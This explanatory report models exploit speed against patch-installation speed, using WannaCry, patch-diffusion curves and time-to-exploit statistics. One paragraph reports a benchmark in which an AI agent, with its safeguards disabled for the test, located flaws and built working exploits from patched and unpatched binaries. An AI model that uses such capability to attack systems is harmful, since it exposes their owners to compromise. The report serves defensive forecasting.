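# Forecasting AI Exploit Speed Against Patching Speed with Worm and Patch-Diffusion Models

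## What exploits, patches and exposure windows are

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers never intended, such as hand over files or run the outsider's commands. A patch is an update that removes the flaw. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses the flaw to break into a system. Flaws are common. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) used a copy of the main public catalog of flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), with 418,263 records. Once somebody finds a flaw, attackers need time to build an exploit, and defenders need time to write a patch and install it on every machine that runs the program. Forecasts of exploit speed against patching speed compare those two times to estimate how long machines stay open to attack and how far an attack spreads before patching stops it.

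### WannaCry, March to May 2017

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 illustrates most of the problem, and official records date most of its steps. The flaw was in the part of Microsoft Windows that computers use to share files within an organization. The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about it before Microsoft did and told the company privately, according to the press report in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017, according to an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice. The patch covered only the versions of Windows that Microsoft then supported, which left out Windows XP and Windows 8.

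On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a set of NSA exploits on the internet, including EternalBlue, which worked against this flaw. The affidavit dates the leak to 15 April, but *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives the 14th, as does Roberts's news story from that afternoon, *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (2017). The headline needed correcting by the end of the night, when Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed EternalBlue among the exploits that existing updates already stopped. On 9 May RiskSense, a security company, published its own version of the exploit so that testers could check their clients' machines. BAE Systems later reported that WannaCry's makers had probably copied part of it. If so, they launched the attack only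 three days after RiskSense published its version.

The attack began on Friday 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. WannaCry was a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a human operator. It encrypted the files on the computers it reached and demanded roughly $300 in Bitcoin. The first reports came in at about 4 a.m. on the US East Coast, according to CISA's *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware* (2017). According to Europol, the EU's police agency, the worm infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day. Smart (2018) cites this figure in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*, the official review for England's National Health Service (NHS). The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives lower figures of more than 200,000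 computers in at least 100 countries. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher stopped the spread by activating a kill switch, a mechanism inside the worm that shut it down.

The worm did not target the NHS, but it disrupted services across England. It affected at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, a count revised from 81 after some trusts disputed their classification. The worm locked 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, often because staff had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. Officials counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated about 19,494 in total, including expected follow-up visits. No NHS body reported harm to a patient. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience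 in health and care* (2018) estimates the cost at about £92 million, made up of £19 million of lost care and £73 million of IT work, nearly all of it done after the attack. The department did not collect cost data at the time, so the total rests on assumptions about how much specialist help each trust needed.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. According to the National Audit Office, NHS Digital, the service's IT body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. Smart writes that none of the 80 affected organizations had done so, though the evidence he cites covers only the infected ones. A properly managed firewall would have protected even an unpatched trust. The infected doctors' practices had gone without the patch for two months, but NHS teams and their contractors rebuilt and patched all of them within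 a week of the attack, 95% by 17 May and the rest by 19 May.

### The life of a flaw

The history of a flaw has roughly seven events. A programmer creates it, somebody finds it, the finder reports it to the maker, the maker writes a patch, the flaw becomes public, attackers exploit it, and the owners of the affected machines install the patch one by one. The order can change, and some events may never happen. The flaw's becoming public is called disclosure, and it often happens on the day the patch is released, as it did in March 2017. The table lists the intervals between events and who has work to do in each.

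| Interval | Who is at work | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| Created to found | Nobody | Length unknown; Windows XP already had the flaw |
| Found to reported | The finder, who may be an attacker | Length unknown; the NSA held an exploit |
| Reported to patch release | Defenders: the software's maker | Ended on 14 March 2017 |
| Patch release to exploit | Attackers | 31 days to the public leak, 59 to the worm |
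| Patch release to installation | Defenders: each machine's owner | Up to 66 days for the infected doctors' practices |

The last two intervals start on the same day, and most forecasts are about which one ends first. The earlier intervals are harder to study. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used a 2015 framework that names nine dates in the life of a flaw, from its introduction to the day an organization puts the fix in place. They looked for those dates in public records of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws and a dated patch for 15.7%, but they could not find the date on which somebody told the maker for any of them. It is therefore nearly impossible to measure from open data how quickly makers write patches, at least for the flaws that attackers use.

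The release of the patch also separates zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists, from n-days, which they use afterward. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated methods for repairing flaws, uses this distinction. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, instead defines a zero-day attack as one on a previously unknown flaw. The two tests usually agree, but on 12 May 2017 they disagreed about Windows XP, which still ran on about 5% of the NHS's machines. The flaw was well known in the field by then, but Microsoft didn't release a patch for XP until 13 May. By the patch test, the same worm was using a zero-day against XP and an n-day against Windows 7. The forecasts depend on whether owners could have installed a patch, so its release is the more useful marker.

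Attackers can hold a zero-day for a long time. Bilge and Dumitraş, in an older study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Eighteen cases are few, but the pattern fits WannaCry. At first only the NSA had the exploit, and mass infection came after the patch, when the exploit was available to anyone.

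Time to exploit, the usual measure of attackers' speed, is the number of days from disclosure to the first observed attack. It is negative when attackers were using the flaw before it was disclosed.

### Why a patch helps attackers first

A patch changes the faulty part of a program and leaves most of the rest unchanged. Anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them, and the flaw is likely to be among the differences. Releasing a patch to customers therefore also lets attackers make this comparison.

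*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI agents gain from comparing a program before and after a patch. Its 100 tasks come from real flaws in 53 widely used open-source projects. The agents got both versions only in compiled form, which is harder to read than source code, and no description of the flaw. The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 with its safeguards switched off for the experiment, located the flaw in 88% of tasks and produced a working exploit in 20%. On a subset of 20 tasks, it succeeded on five (25%) with the patched version and two (10%) without it. With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is expected. The main tests ran without some protections that compilers commonly add. With those turned on, the agent could still exploit two of the 20 programs it had broken before.

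Attackers may not have to wait for a flaw to be announced. *PoCEvolve* (2026) notes that open-source developers often publish corrected code before anyone discloses that it fixed a security problem. In that gap, an attacker can work out the flaw while users have no reason to update quickly. Attackers may not even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software maintainer whose own AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, starting from only a rough idea of the problem. This is one person's experience, and he knew the software well.

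Releasing patches is still wise, since a flaw without a patch stays open to whoever finds it next. But a patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and several parties may stand between the first fix and the machine. Android phones, for example, run on the Linux kernel, a shared core that volunteers and many companies maintain together. A fix goes into the kernel first, and then the phone's maker has to carry it over. *Aftershock* (2026) measured that delay for Google's Pixel devices. Among fixes that did arrive, the median delay was 181 days from the original fix and 149.5 days from public disclosure. Writing patches rarely holds defenders up. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, about 80% of flaws have a patch ready on the day of disclosure, but installation is much slower.

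### The exposure window and the forecasting question

The exposure window is the time during which a machine is unpatched and an exploit for its flaw exists. Both conditions have to hold. If the exploit appears before the machine gets its patch, the window lasts from the one day to the other:

exposure = installation day − exploit day

A computer patched before an exploit appears has no exposure to it. If exposure is counted from the public leak of the exploit on 14 April 2017, a Windows 7 computer patched on 10 April had none, even though its owner installed the patch nearly four weeks after its release. One patched on 1 May was exposed for 17 days, which happened to end before the WannaCry worm struck. One that was never patched had been exposed for 28 days when the worm arrived.

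Other authors use the term more broadly. *Aftershock* starts the window at the fix, whether or not an exploit exists yet, which would give that last computer 59 days instead of 28. The 31-day difference is the time between the fix and the exploit becoming public. If attackers could produce exploits on the day of the patch, the two definitions would give the same figure, and every day of delay in patching would be a day of exposure.

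Attackers are moving in that direction. In the data that *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces, the median time to exploit for flaws attacked in 2025 was already zero. Forecasters compare exploit speed with patching speed using two averages. The mean exploit time, E, is the average number of days from a patch's release until a working exploit exists. The mean patch time, P, is the average number of days from that release until a given machine has installed the patch. Forecasters want to know how much longer machines would stay exposed, and how much more damage would follow, if E fell from weeks to hours while P stayed the same.

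The effect of a faster exploit depends on how quickly a machine is patched and how exposure is measured. Three hypothetical machines install a patch after 7, 30 and 200 days. If the exploit takes 21 days, their exposure windows last 0, 9 and 179 days. If it takes six hours, the windows last 6.75, 29.75 and 199.75 days. The first machine becomes exposed, the second machine's window more than triples, and the third's grows by about 12%. No window grows by more than the 20.75 days the attackers saved. Total exposure rises by only about a quarter, but all three machines are now vulnerable to an attack on day 5, which was previously impossible.

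Damage is even harder to infer from exposure. The NHS's unpatched computers had been exposed to the leaked exploit for four weeks without a national emergency. Then a worm that spread for less than a day disrupted normal NHS service for a week. The damage from a longer window depends on whether anyone attacks during it and how fast the attack spreads compared with the patching.

One speed is not enough to answer these questions, because machines install patches on very different days and security depends on several speeds at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that what matters is how fast attack, discovery and patching happen relative to one another. A model combines these speeds in one calculation and requires its builders to state their assumptions about each. CSET expects stating those assumptions to be more useful than any particular recommendation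 the model produces.

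## How quickly patches reach vulnerable machines

The mean patch time, P, reduces thousands or millions of separate installation days to one number. The underlying patch diffusion curve plots the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched against the days since the patch came out. The curve starts near 100% and falls as owners install the patch. Its half-life is the time it takes for half of the remaining unpatched machines to get the patch. The curve's shape matters as much as the average because an exploit that arrives on day 10 can hit any machine still unpatched, and two curves with the same P can have very different shares of unpatched machines that day.

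### Scans, agents and update logs

Researchers can track how quickly patches spread by probing machines over the internet. In July 2002, OpenSSL's developers announced a flaw that let attackers take over a server running OpenSSL, a free program that many web servers use to encrypt traffic. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 servers from the day of the announcement. He found them by searching Google for 10,000 random dictionary words and keeping the secure sites that ran OpenSSL. Twice a day, he sent each server a harmless test message that patched and unpatched servers answered differently.

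Scans provide direct evidence of patching, but only for machines that accept connections from anyone on the internet, so they miss browsers and document readers. Rescorla's sample also left out sites that Google did not list, and about ten servers kept switching between fixed and unfixed, probably because several machines shared one address.

Software installed on the machines themselves can track patching in more programs. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used five years of records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers to track how fast patches for 1,593 flaws spread in ten desktop programs. Some computers dropped out of the data before they were patched, for instance because the owner removed Symantec, and excluding them would have made patching look faster than it was. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator,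 a method from medical survival studies that counts a computer as unpatched until the day it leaves and then removes it from the total. The data covered only people who ran Symantec's software and agreed to share records, and 56% of the computers were in the United States. The records did not show when somebody uninstalled a program, so a computer without the program could still be counted as vulnerable.

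Update logs kept by the company that distributes the patches cover the most machines. According to Nappa and colleagues, Gkantsidis and colleagues analyzed requests from 300 million Windows Update users and found that 80% received a patch within 24 hours. These logs omit machines whose administrators have turned off automatic updates, as companies often do.

Estimates of patching speed can vary greatly with the method used. Dübendorfer and Frei studied visits to Google's web servers and found that 97% of active copies of the Chrome browser had moved to a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues found that patches took 246 days to reach 90% of computers with a vulnerable Chrome. Their count includes copies that people installed and then forgot, which the first study missed because they never visit Google. They also showed that forgotten copies are still a risk, because attackers can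 sometimes make a computer open an old program that its owner no longer uses.

### The exponential curve

The simplest model gives every unpatched machine the same chance of getting the patch on any given day, however long it has already waited. If that chance is 1/P per day, the unpatched share u falls in proportion to itself:

du/dt = −u/P, so u(t) = exp(−t/P)

The average wait under this curve is P days. Setting u to one half gives the half-life:

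half-life = P × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 P

The half-life is shorter than the mean because a minority of machines patched very late raises the mean. The half-life is also constant along the curve, so if half of the machines are unpatched after 30 days, a quarter will be unpatched after 60 and an eighth after 90.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use this form with P = 144 days. They derive P from an earlier finding that about half of all flaws have half of their patches installed within about 100 days (100 / ln 2 ≈ 144). Their curve leaves 81% of machines unpatched after 30 days and 8% after a year. They note that the data did not separate the time to write a patch from the time to install it, so installation alone may be somewhat faster. The curve describes a median flaw, so about half of all flaws are patched more slowly.

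Company networks have usually appeared to patch faster. Qualys' *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* draws on 104 million scans that customers of Qualys, a security company, ran in 2008. eWeek reported the half-life it found as 29.5 days, almost unchanged since 2004. With the exponential form, that half-life gives a P of about 43 days, less than a third of Lohn and Jackson's. Companies that pay for regular scans probably patch sooner than others, so neither number is the right P for the internet as a whole.

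### Floors and second waves

Rescorla's servers did not follow a plain exponential. He fitted this curve to the first four weeks:

u(t) = 0.36 exp(−0.11 t) + 0.60

The rate of 0.11 per day corresponds to a P of 9 days and a half-life of 6.3 days, but it applies only to the 36% of servers whose administrators were going to patch. The vulnerable share levels off at 0.60. Administrators fixed 16% of the sample within a day, patching nearly stopped after three weeks, and 60% of the servers were still vulnerable on day 27. More than half were still unpatched six weeks later, so 6.3 days is not the half-life of the whole population.

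P also has no finite value if the average includes the floor, the machines that are never patched. So in practice P describes only the machines that eventually get the patch, and a forecast needs the size of the floor as a separate input.

The Slapper worm, which spread through the OpenSSL flaw, was reported on 13 September 2002, 45 days after the flaw was announced. Administrators then began a second round of patching, which cut the share of vulnerable servers from almost 60% toward a new plateau of about a third. One hosting company that had ignored the original announcement fixed all its servers. Rescorla concluded that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act on a patch, those who wait for an attack, and those who do neither. He warned against reading too much into one event. The 891 servers in the sample were also not fully independent, because large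 hosting companies ran many of them.

Still, the same thing has happened elsewhere. After the Code Red worm of 2001, patching was slow until the worm began to spread again two weeks later. The infected doctors' practices in England also got their patch only after WannaCry struck. An attack that people notice therefore speeds up patching, at least on machines it has not yet reached. A fixed P cannot represent this dependence on what attackers do.

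The share of vulnerable computers can also rise again after it falls. Some printer drivers install an old copy of Adobe Reader so that people can open the manual, which makes a patched computer vulnerable again. About half of the computers in Nappa and colleagues' data had Adobe's Flash player in two places, as a browser plug-in and inside another Adobe product.

### Flaws that attackers already use

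The best recent patching curves cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV), CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have used. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) follows 1.01 billion cases over four years, including unresolved ones, where a case is one listed flaw on one machine. It measures time from the day CISA adds the flaw to the catalog, which may be long after the patch came out. The curves therefore show how owners respond to a warning of real attacks, which is closer to Rescorla's second wave of patching than to his first.

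The table compares the share of cases still open in the latest year, from November 2024 to October 2025, with three models. The first two are exponentials, one with P set at 27 days to match the measurement at day 28 and the other with Lohn and Jackson's P of 144 days. The third splits the machines into three groups: 62% have a P of 10 days, 30% have a P of 105 days, and 8% never get the patch.

| Days since listing | Measured | P = 27 | P = 144 | Three groups |
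|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | 77% | 95% | 67% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 35% | 82% | 35% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 3% | 53% | 21% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 0.1% | 28% | 13% |
| 364 | 9.0% | under 0.001% | 8% | 9% |

No single value of P fits the data. A value that fits the first month predicts that almost no machines are exposed after three months, when a fifth of the cases are actually still open. The value of 144 days roughly matches the end of the period but predicts more than twice as many open machines at day 28 as there were. The three-group curve fits well, but it has four adjustable numbers for five measurements, so the fit doesn't prove that the three groups exist. It also misses the starting point, because owners had already closed about 14% of the cases when CISA listed the flaw. In this curve, machines that get the patch wait 41 days on average, and the slow group accounts for about five-sixths of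 the total waiting time.

Between day 280 and day 364, the measured share of unfixed cases fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, leaving about 47 million cases unlikely to be fixed. Some of the later figures are rough because flaws that CISA listed near the end of the year were observed for less time. Qualys says this can make the unfixed share look slightly lower than it is.

The year before, a smaller share was still open at every milestone, with 27.0% at day 28 and 5.1% at day 364. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found a similar slowdown. Organizations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix them fully rose from 32 to 43 days. The data covered more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. The median organization also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

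Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, nevertheless reports a median of nine days from detection to fix. The two figures measure different things. Qualys counts each machine separately and includes only the cases that somebody closed, while Verizon counts the time until an organization has finished with a flaw. Finishing takes longer than the typical installation because it depends on the slowest machine. If installation times were exponential with a median of nine days, P would be 13 days, and the average wait for the last of ten machines would be

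13 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 38 days

That is already close to Verizon's median, though real organizations have anywhere from a few machines to many thousands.

Qualys also uses the nine-day median to argue that defenders kept up their speed in 2025 but were overwhelmed by volume, since the number of cases grew by 78%. Its proposed answer is an automated system that it sells. The number of cases did grow, but the argument about speed is weak because the median covers only closed cases and can stay at nine days while more and more cases stay open. In Qualys' own figures, the share of cases still open a week after CISA's listing rose from 60.0% to 68.1%, while the share still open a week after the customer's scanner first found the flaw rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%. Much of the first-week decline thus seems to have come before detection, which more staff to install patches would not fix.

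### Browsers, servers and equipment nobody updates

A patching forecast that fits laptops can be far too optimistic for routers. The next table gives the number of days until half the machines had the patch. The older figures come from Nappa and colleagues' survival analysis and are medians across many flaws. The Qualys figures cover only closed cases, so they make patching look faster than it was.

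| Program or equipment | Days to half patched | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2008–2012 | 15 | Nappa and colleagues |
| Firefox, 2008–2012 | 36 | Nappa and colleagues |
| Microsoft Word, 2008–2012 | 79 | Nappa and colleagues |
| Adobe Reader, 2008–2012 | 188 | Nappa and colleagues |
| Company PCs and their programs, 2022–2025 | Usually under 14 | Qualys |
| Oracle WebLogic, server software | 125 | Qualys |
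| Cisco IOS XE, network equipment | 232 | Qualys |

Chrome, which updated itself from its first version, was the only one of the ten desktop programs to get most of its patches onto 90% of vulnerable computers. Patches for Wireshark, a network traffic inspection tool that users had to update by hand, did not reach half of vulnerable computers for any group of flaws. On phones, the delay often comes before the owner has anything to install, as *Aftershock* found for Google's Pixels. Nappa and colleagues cite an older median delay of 30 to 40 weeks for fixes to Android's core and drivers.

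Company servers have the longest tails of unpatched machines. Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a common framework for building web applications, took a median of 49 days to close and an average of 266. That average is 5.4 times the median, compared with 1.44 times on an exponential curve. A few systems that their owners are unwilling to restart, or don't know they have, account for most of that exposure.

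Network edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that let staff log in from home, face the internet directly. Attackers had exploited most of the edge-device flaws in Qualys' sample before disclosure, so even same-day patching would have left devices exposed for a time. The sample contains 52 flaws with unusually complete histories and probably overrepresents famous ones.

Unsupported equipment follows a different curve. If no patch exists, the unpatched share falls only as owners replace the machine or the software. Rescorla found a similar pattern with OpenSSL. Administrators fixed about 70% of the servers that had been running the newest version, under 10% of those on some older versions, and none on the oldest. After a 2008 flaw in the Debian operating system produced weak encryption keys, many sites replaced theirs only when their security certificates expired, and 30% of servers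 were still vulnerable six months later. Industrial controllers probably resemble these cases more than they resemble Chrome, but Qualys' data covers only PCs, edge devices and back-end systems, with no category for controllers, so anyone forecasting for factories or power plants has to assume a patch curve.

### Why installation takes weeks

Much of the delay is deliberate. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) explains that owners who patch too soon may install a faulty patch and break a working system, while those who patch too late may be attacked. The 2002 OpenSSL repair shows that the first worry is reasonable. The initial release left a way to crash servers, its replacement had trouble installing, and a third release followed a day later. By day 27, fewer than 5% of the servers Rescorla studied ran the third release,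 and most administrators who had upgraded once had not upgraded again.

To limit this risk, organizations patch on a schedule. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday a month so that customers can plan their testing. Ramos, as summarized by Nappa and colleagues, found a half-life of 20 to 30 days in data from 30 million Qualys scans, with slower patching when a fix came out on an irregular schedule. Many companies then allow changes to important systems only during a change window, a fixed period when an interruption does little harm. If a window comes every 30 days and a patch is ready at a random time, the average wait is 15 days and the longest is 30. A week of testing beforehand raises those figures to 22 and 37 days, even with enough diligent staff.

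Inside one company, the patching curve moves in steps, and the smooth curves in the research come from adding many companies' curves together. Rescorla's sample is small enough that the steps still show. Two of the largest drops in his data, in the second week of August 2002, came from two hosting companies each updating many servers at once. He also saw more patching on weekdays than at weekends.

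Software makers and large companies often add a staged rollout, sending the patch to a small share of machines first and watching for trouble. Suppose 1% get it immediately, 10% by day 2, half by day 5 and everyone by day 9, each stage arriving on its last day. The average delay is

0.09 × 2 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.50 × 9 = 6.7 days

This caution adds little risk when exploits take a month to appear. If they appear on the first day, the deliberate delay leaves half of the machines exposed for nine days.

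Other organizations have no patching schedule. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that many firms underinvest in security because they don't expect to be attacked, and that this was often a reasonable assumption when skilled attackers were scarce.

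### What has made patching faster

Automatic updates have the clearest effect on patching speed. Gkantsidis and colleagues found 90% of Windows Update users fully up to date, compared with fewer than 5% before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default. Nappa and colleagues compared versions of desktop programs that updated silently with versions that needed the user's help. Patches reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones. For Adobe Reader, silent updates reduced the time from 97 days to 62. Several programs switched to silent updates during the study, and other things changed too, so silent updating may not explain the whole difference.

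Patching speed depends about as much on who runs the machine. The same researchers identified 369 computers that probably belonged to security analysts, judging by the tools on them. Half of these were patched within 18 days, compared with 45 days for all users. Rescorla found that 71% of servers run by operators with one to four machines were vulnerable on day 27, compared with 15% at the largest host. As websites move to large hosting companies, the average server should get its patches sooner, though a mistake by one host would affect many sites.

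CISA started the KEV catalog in November 2021 and requires federal civilian agencies to fix listed flaws by a set date. Many private companies follow the list voluntarily. Among Qualys' customers, the share of cases open after 28 days fell from 44.6% in the catalog's first year to 34.8% and then 27.0%, before rising to 35.0% in 2025. The catalog may have contributed to the early improvement, but there is no comparison group, and organizations were still learning to use the list in the first year. In 2025, some owners closed a total of 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaws, 30% more than the year before. The total number of cases grew faster, so the share closed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

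The share of cases still open seven days after detection has hardly changed, staying between 58% and 64% in each of the four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon's analysts suggested this could be a "speed of light" for patching that waits on human sorting, change windows and approvals. That limit comes from how companies work. Windows Update reached 80% of its users in a day because it needed nobody's approval. Companies could change their process for some machines, though more systems would break.

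In 2026 CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04, on which flaws federal agencies should fix first. As Aspen Digital (2026) describes it, the order depends on whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. Better ordering could reduce the most dangerous exposure without anyone installing more patches. The directive came too late to affect Qualys' curves, which end in October 2025.

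The same timing problem limits what the 2026 reports can show about AI. Verizon's data end in November 2025. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that they predate Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding flaws alarmed the industry in April 2026. The surge in discoveries that followed therefore cannot have caused the slower patching of 2025, and the data cannot test whether the newest tools help owners install patches. They do show that the AI tools defenders had by late 2025 did not stop the median from getting worse.

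Aspen Digital concluded in the summer of 2026 that AI had sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. For installation times it cites Verizon's figure of 43 days, so it adds no newer measurement of deployment. The rest of its evidence is about writing patches. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of an estimated 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. Qualys proposes that AI agents confirm which flaws attackers could exploit on a given network and then start the repair. For servers and network equipment, where testing and downtime cause much of the delay, even that plan relies on temporary protections, such as blocking traffic to the machine, until the patch's scheduled change window.

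## How quickly attackers turn a known flaw into an attack

Companies take weeks to install patches, so a flaw's danger depends on how early in those weeks attackers can exploit it. Reports on attackers' speed often confuse three times. Writing time is how long someone who knows about a flaw needs to produce a working exploit. Time to exploit runs from disclosure to the first observed attack. Time to widespread attack runs from disclosure until many groups are using the flaw against many targets, when most owners of ordinary machines are at risk.

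A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows how these times differ. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. The time to exploit was therefore at most four days, and the attacks had begun to spread within a week, but only the attackers know how long the exploits took to write.

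Forecasting models need the mean exploit time, E, which is the average time attackers take to write an exploit, counted from the patch's release. Security companies mostly publish the time to exploit instead, which is based on observed attacks, because they can't see attackers' unfinished work. An observed attack proves only that an exploit existed by that day, and the exploit may be much older, as EternalBlue was when WannaCry's makers used it.

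### Writing an exploit before AI agents

The best-known figure for writing time comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report from the US research institute RAND. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built. Once the developers had found a flaw they could use, they took a median of 22 days to finish a working exploit. The developers were skilled, and the software's makers did not know about the flaws. The developers therefore had no patch to learn from and no need to finish before users installed one, so 22 days is a poor guide to E.

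A patch can help attackers write an exploit much faster. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues used software to compare the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs. The software produced an exploit for all five, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The method covered only flaws in which a program accepts input it should reject and the patch adds the missing check. The researchers concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has received a patch also has an exploit.

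The security company Errata Security, in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), objected that these were not working exploits. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the old program break a safety rule, which can include an input that crashes the program without giving the attacker control of the machine. Errata divided the job into five steps and judged that the researchers had automated the quickest one, which rarely took a person more than a couple of minutes. Another step could take several days in the harder cases, about half of the total.

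Errata still thought defenders had reason to worry, because it expected that somebody would probably have a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch. Its own staff managed this a couple of times a month. So in 2008 the best teams could turn a patch into an exploit within about a day, at least for the flaws that interested them most. AI can take only hours off that time. It could do much more to increase how many flaws attackers exploit this quickly and how many people can do it.

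### Mandiant's averages

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes the most quoted figures for time to exploit. It averages the days between the patch and the first known attack for flaws that attackers have used.

| When the flaws became public | Average time to exploit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | −19 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | −12 |
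| 2023 | 5 days | −27 |
| 2024 | −1 day | −6 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | −6 |

The figures up to early 2021 come from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary for security researchers that measures time from public disclosure. The next two come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, which measures time from the patch's release. Disclosure and patch release often happen on the same day. The two negative figures come from the same outlet's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

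The sample for 2021 and 2022 contained 246 flaws. The 2023 sample contained 138, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on Google's security forum. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, calls the figure for 2025 an estimate and gives no sample size.

A negative average does not mean that attackers beat every patch. Suppose attackers used seven zero-days for 22 days before the patch and first used three n-days 28 days after it. The average is

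(7 × (−22) + 3 × 28) / 10 = −7 days

Owners still had four weeks to patch the three n-days. For the zero-days, prompt patching could not have prevented the first attacks, though it could have stopped later ones.

The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, because those flaws have no date of first attack. About 29,000 flaws entered the CVE catalog in 2023, and Mandiant's figure covers 138 of them. Applying an average of −7 days to next month's patches would imply that attackers had already exploited nearly all of those flaws, but they will probably never exploit more than a small fraction.

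The average also depends on the mix of zero-days and n-days. According to Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*, the share of zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–2022 to 70% in 2023. That lowers the average even if attackers get no faster, by eight percentage points multiplied by the gap in days between the average n-day attack and the average zero-day attack. The gap would have to be almost a year to explain the whole fall of 27 days, so something else probably changed too.

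The mix of zero-days and n-days explains even less of the later decline. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counted 90 zero-days among the flaws disclosed in 2025, about 71% of the 127 exploited flaws it recorded for the year. Mandiant found nearly the same share in 2023. If the two counts are comparable, attackers must have exploited n-days sooner or used zero-days for longer before a patch arrived. Longer use of zero-days would make the average more negative even if attackers wrote exploits no faster, for instance because makers took longer to write patches or investigators found earlier traces of attacks.

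CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims and investigators often keep the date of a first attack private or give only the month or quarter, so some dates in the sample are estimates. Undiscovered early attacks make attackers look slower than they were. Mandiant also published the 2025 figure within months of the end of the year, too early to include 2025 flaws that attackers would first use later. Leaving those out lowers the average and makes attackers look faster.

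More sensors also mean earlier first sightings, so part of any trend in first sightings may reflect wider monitoring. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) draws on 500,000 servers that share records of attacks. It quotes VulnCheck, which also tracks exploited flaws, as finding that adding CrowdSec as a source brought one of the largest increases in first reports during 2025.

These problems make Mandiant's average unsuitable as a direct value for E. The usual exponential model of exploit times starts on the day of the patch and cannot have a negative mean. A forecaster can instead treat zero-days as a separate group whose exploits exist from day 0 and estimate E from n-days alone.

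### Speed before AI agents

Most of the fall happened before attackers had capable AI agents. The largest drop in Mandiant's series came in 2023, and the average was already below zero in 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Other data from before AI agents also show fast attacks. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, examined 50 of the most notable flaws and attacks of 2022. The median time to exploitation was one day, and attackers used 56% of the flaws within a week of disclosure. Rapid7's comparisons with earlier years imply that this share was about 30% in 2020 and 50% in 2021.

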